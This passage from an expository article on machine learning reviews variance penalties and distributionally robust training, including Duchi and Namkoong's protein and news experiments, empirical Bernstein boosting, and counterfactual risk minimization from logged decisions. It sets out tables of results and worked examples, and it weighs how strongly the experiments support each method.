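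| Radius χ² | Error rate | Error rate, cut | Error rate, not cut | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 0.034 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 0.34 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| 3.4 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the rarer class. However, the average logistic loss, the risk the theorem is about, got steadily worse. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why the error rate improved at the same time.

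The best result also came from a very large radius, χ² = 3.4, at which the last term of the guarantee alone is more than six times the largest possible loss. A ball of that size contains distributions that put all the weight on 23% of the examples, close to the share of the rarer class. The result therefore supports training against large changes in the mix of examples, but is only weak evidence for a small penalty that corrects for sampling error.

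The second test used about 804,000 Reuters news articles in four categories. With ordinary training, the classifier identified only 68% of the articles in the rarest category, economics. With robust training at a radius of about 2.5, it identified 77%, while its precision on economics fell from 89% to 87%. At a radius ten times as large, precision fell to 75%.

### Empirical Bernstein boosting

Boosting combines many simple classifiers into an accurate one. AdaBoost, the best-known method, adds one classifier at a time and gives more weight to examples that the combination still gets wrong. This minimises the average of an exponential loss. *Empirical Bernstein Boosting* (Shivaswamy and Jebara, 2010) adds a penalty on the sample variance of that loss.

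Their first algorithm, EBBoost, has to try every possible simple classifier at each step. This is feasible for decision stumps, which compare one feature with a threshold, but not for decision trees. Their later paper, *Variance Penalizing AdaBoost* (2011), solves the problem with an upper bound on the penalised objective that turns the penalty into weights on single examples. If AdaBoost would give an example the weight w, the new algorithm, VadaBoost, trains the next classifier with the weight

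λnw² + (1 − λ)w

for a λ between 0 and 1. The squared term increases the influence of the hardest examples.

With stumps, EBBoost had a lower test error than AdaBoost on 17 of 18 data sets and tied on the other, but the typical gain was only about 0.2 percentage points. With trees, VadaBoost had a lower error on 15 of the 18. Some of the gain may come from having an extra setting to tune, since with stumps RQP-Boost, another method with a tuned penalty, also beat AdaBoost on 17 of the data sets. The empirical Bernstein bound does not apply directly here, because the exponential loss has no upper limit.

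### Learning from logged decisions

The case for a variance penalty is stronger when the candidates' losses have very different variances. This happens when a system learns from records of past decisions. A website, for example, records which advertisement it showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. The rule for choosing advertisements is called a policy. If the old policy chose at random with known probabilities, one can estimate how well a new policy would have done by weighting each record. The weight is the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice divided by the old policy's.

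Suppose the old policy showed advertisement A to 99% of visitors and B to 1%, and visitors click on either 5% of the time. From 10,000 records, the estimated click rate of a policy that always shows A has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. For a policy that always shows B, the standard error is 2.2 points, because only about 100 records involve B and each has a weight of 100. Choosing among many policies by their estimates alone tends to select one like the second, because the estimates most inflated by chance come from policies with large weights.

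*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) applies Maurer and Pontil's penalty to the weighted losses. It clips the weights at a maximum and rescales the losses to lie between −1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. A policy that avoids every recorded choice has weights of zero, so its estimated loss is zero with no variance. Such a policy would look perfect if losses were positive, but the rescaling makes zero the worst possible estimate.

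Negative losses also remove the need to correct for clipping. Reducing the weight on a negative loss raises the estimate, so an upper bound on the clipped risk is also an upper bound on the true risk. Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound then applies, with its last term multiplied by the largest weight. According to *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018), which builds on this work, the bound's dominant term is of order 1/n when the variance of the weighted losses is small enough.

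Swaminathan and Joachims tested their algorithm, POEM, on four data sets in which each item can have several labels. They simulated the records with a weak policy trained on 5% of the data. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item over ten runs. The last column is for a model trained on the correct labels, which the other methods were not given.

| Data set | Old policy | Weighted losses only | With variance penalty | Correct labels |
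|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL (news articles) | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

The penalty helped in every case, with gains ranging from 0.3% on LYRL to 22% on TMC. The gain also depended on the optimiser. With one that processes the data in small batches, the penalty reduced the loss on Scene by 25% instead of 2%.

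If λ is too large, the method is useless, because a policy that avoids all the recorded choices gets the best score. The method also cannot make up for a lack of randomness in the old policy. If the website always showed A, even a large number of records contains no information about B.

### Training against a real shift

The ball that corresponds to a variance penalty has a radius of χ² = λ²/n, so it shrinks as the sample grows, as sampling error does. The size of a real shift does not depend on the sample size. In the earlier example of a disease that goes from 1% to 5% of patients, χ² is 0.16. With λ = 2.5, the ball includes a shift of that size only if there are fewer than 39 examples.

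Suppose that 10% of patients belong to a group that is hard to diagnose. Model A has a loss of 0.10 on other patients and 0.20 on this group, while model B has losses of 0.08 and 0.30. Model B has a lower average loss (0.102 compared with 0.110) but a higher standard deviation (0.066 compared with 0.030). The penalised rule with λ = 2.5 selects A for samples of up to about 126 examples and B for larger ones. For a fixed radius of 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.123 for A and 0.132 for B, so robust training selects A at any sample size. A has the lower average loss only if the group grows to more than a sixth of all patients.

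Training with a fixed radius used to require a lot of computation on large data sets. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) estimate the worst case from small random batches and prove that computation need not grow with the number of examples or parameters. In their experiments, batches of ten examples were enough to make the resulting error negligible, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times less computation than methods that use all the data at every step. They report that robust training generalised better than ordinary training for linear models on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet.

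The user still has to choose the radius, and Poudel's results on stock indices suggest that the training data may be a poor guide.

The protein, news and boosting experiments do not test robustness to a real shift either, because they use random splits of each data set. One can calculate the effect of a change in class frequencies alone from the protein results. If the enzyme cut half of the sequences instead of 21%, and the error rate within each class stayed the same, the overall error rate would be 11.0% with ordinary training and 9.0% with robust training at the largest radius. A shift to new kinds of protein could also change the error rates within the classes, and random splits provide no evidence about that.
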